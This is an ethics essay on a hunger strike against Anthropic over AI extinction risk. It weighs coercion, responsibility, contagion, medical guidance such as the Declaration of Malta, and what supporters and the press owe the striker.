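The demand for a label is easier to defend as persuasion, because Callender is asking Anthropic to tell its users something close to what one of its senior researchers has already said in public. He still puts pressure on the company, but mainly by embarrassing it, as any good protest does.

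Anthropic would lose nearly everything in a full halt, which would also harm employees, customers and patients who might have gained from its research. If the company halted to save Callender's life, one man would have decided a matter affecting millions of people by threatening to harm himself. Someone with the opposite opinion could fast until Anthropic sped up. The case for halting has to rest on the danger of AI, which Callender's fast does not change.

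However, meeting any one of his eight conditions would end the strike, so Anthropic does not have to choose between a halt and his death. The company could put up the label and keep its business. This makes the strike much less coercive than a demand for a halt alone would be.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic would be responsible if Callender died. He chose to fast and can stop on any day, and Anthropic does not have a jailer's duty to keep him alive. But people rightly blame someone who could easily have prevented a death and did not. Agreeing to the label would be more of a sacrifice, since it might drive customers away and encourage further strikes. Anthropic could therefore refuse it without becoming responsible for his death. Ignoring him altogether would be harder to excuse, because a public reply would take very little effort.

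### Whether the fear of extinction justifies the risk

Mikhail Samin, who opposed the 2025 hunger strikes, thinks risking one's life is sometimes justified, and said he would give his own for some small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. He objects that most people who believe they face that choice are mistaken. He wants would-be strikers to work out carefully how their sacrifice would help, and their friends to presume that they have miscalculated, especially when others who share their values think the plan will fail.

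One person who replied to him called the mathematics trivial, and on a simple count of lives it is. If a fast carried a 1% risk of killing the striker, then with about 8 billion people alive, it would save more lives than it took, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800 billion. But nobody can estimate an effect that small, or even tell whether the strike would lower the risk or raise it. If the strike made lawmakers slightly more likely to dismiss the whole movement, the same arithmetic would count against it. The calculation also compares fasting only with doing nothing, but a 22-year-old who fears AI could instead spend decades working against the danger.

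The same critic of Samin argued that people may take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on others, such as when scientists experiment on themselves. This is a good reason not to forbid hunger strikes, but it doesn't show that they are wise. Another participant thought that enough people had martyred themselves uselessly to justify a firm rule against it. He worried that suicidal people would find noble reasons to die when they needed help. Nothing suggests that Callender is suicidal, but the worry applies to anyone who might copy him.

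Others replied that the strikers were not really risking their lives. During his London fast, Michaël Trazzi wrote that he thought a fast of that length was relatively safe and that nearby medics would help in an emergency. He later fainted and stopped on medical advice, so he was perhaps too confident about his safety.

Samin's argument is the more convincing one about a long fast. The prospect of extinction makes success more valuable but not more likely. The danger to Callender also grows every week, while reporters have fewer new things to report.

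### Whether publicity invites imitation

Hunger strikes against AI companies have already spread from one person to another, though only among a few people. TechSpot credits Guido Reichstadter's 2025 fast with inspiring Trazzi's, and both Trazzi and Callender had someone fasting beside them by their third day.

When the magazine Dazed asked Trazzi whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line, he answered, "That's the goal." One critic in the online debate about the 2025 strikes thought that inspiring others was a poor defence of a fast. If the new strikers were also unwilling to die, the company could wait them out too, and if they were willing, the first striker would have drawn them into a greater danger than he accepted himself.

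One reader reported a forum post about Reichstadter's strike to the moderators, arguing that attention would encourage others to harm themselves to get it too. Hiding such protests would be a mistake, because the public has a right to know that someone is fasting and why. But how people write about them matters, because a headline about "40+ days" gives the next striker a number to beat. Young people frightened of AI are probably the readers most likely to try.

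Governments have also used the fear of imitation as an excuse. In 2015 Australia's immigration minister defended force-feeding an asylum seeker by saying that giving in to "emotional blackmail" would bring hundreds or thousands more hunger strikes. His prediction might justify refusing a demand, but it cannot justify force-feeding a competent person.

### What doctors owe a hunger striker

The main international guidance for doctors is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017). It is a statement of professional ethics, not a law. Under the declaration, a doctor must first establish that the striker is mentally capable of making the decision and is making it freely. The doctor should examine him, explain the dangers in plain language, and ask him to repeat what he has understood. The two should then talk privately every day about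 whether he wants to continue and what he would want done if he could no longer communicate.

Doctors may not put undue pressure on a striker to stop, or make treatment depend on his stopping. Force-feeding a competent person is "never ethically acceptable", even to save his life. If he loses the capacity to decide, doctors should generally follow any refusal of treatment he made freely beforehand. They may set it aside in rare cases, for instance if they believe someone forced him to make it. If he left no instructions, they must act in what they judge to be his best interests, taking account of wishes he expressed earlier.

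During the 1981 strike, several families authorised treatment once their sons or husbands had lost consciousness, which saved the men's lives. Under the Declaration, a doctor who knew that such a man had freely refused treatment in advance would normally have had to let him die. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) contrasts the association's ban on force-feeding with a European Court of Human Rights ruling that a state may force-feed a prisoner to save his life.

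Callender's case should be easier. If he collapsed and had left no instructions, his public promise to stop at certain limits would be strong evidence that he wanted treatment. The greater risk is that no doctor will be there to notice he needs it. *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes* (Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild, 2024) points out that research and the association's guidance deal almost exclusively with strikes in detention, where a doctor is already responsible for the striker. Callender is striking on Howard Street and has to find his own.

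### What bystanders, Anthropic and the press owe him

People's duties to Callender depend partly on whether they see his strike as an appeal or a threat.

| | If the strike is mainly persuasion | If the strike is mainly coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | Listen to his argument and judge it on its merits | Decline to add to the pressure, and encourage him to protest in another way |
| Anthropic | Answer the demand publicly, with reasons | Refuse if the demand is wrong, without mocking or provoking him |
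| The press | Explain the argument and check it | Avoid making his physical decline the story |

Anthropic could do what both views require by meeting him and publishing its reasons for accepting or refusing the label. A meeting would not commit the company to anything. Anthropic could also offer him access to a doctor, as long as the doctor worked for him and did not report to the company.

Supporters have a duty to make it easy for Callender to stop, which is easy to forget when they admire him. They should tell him that nobody will think less of him or his cause if he ends the strike. Praising him for reaching another day makes stopping harder. Anyone who sees him collapse or become confused should call an ambulance at once, whatever they think of his demands.
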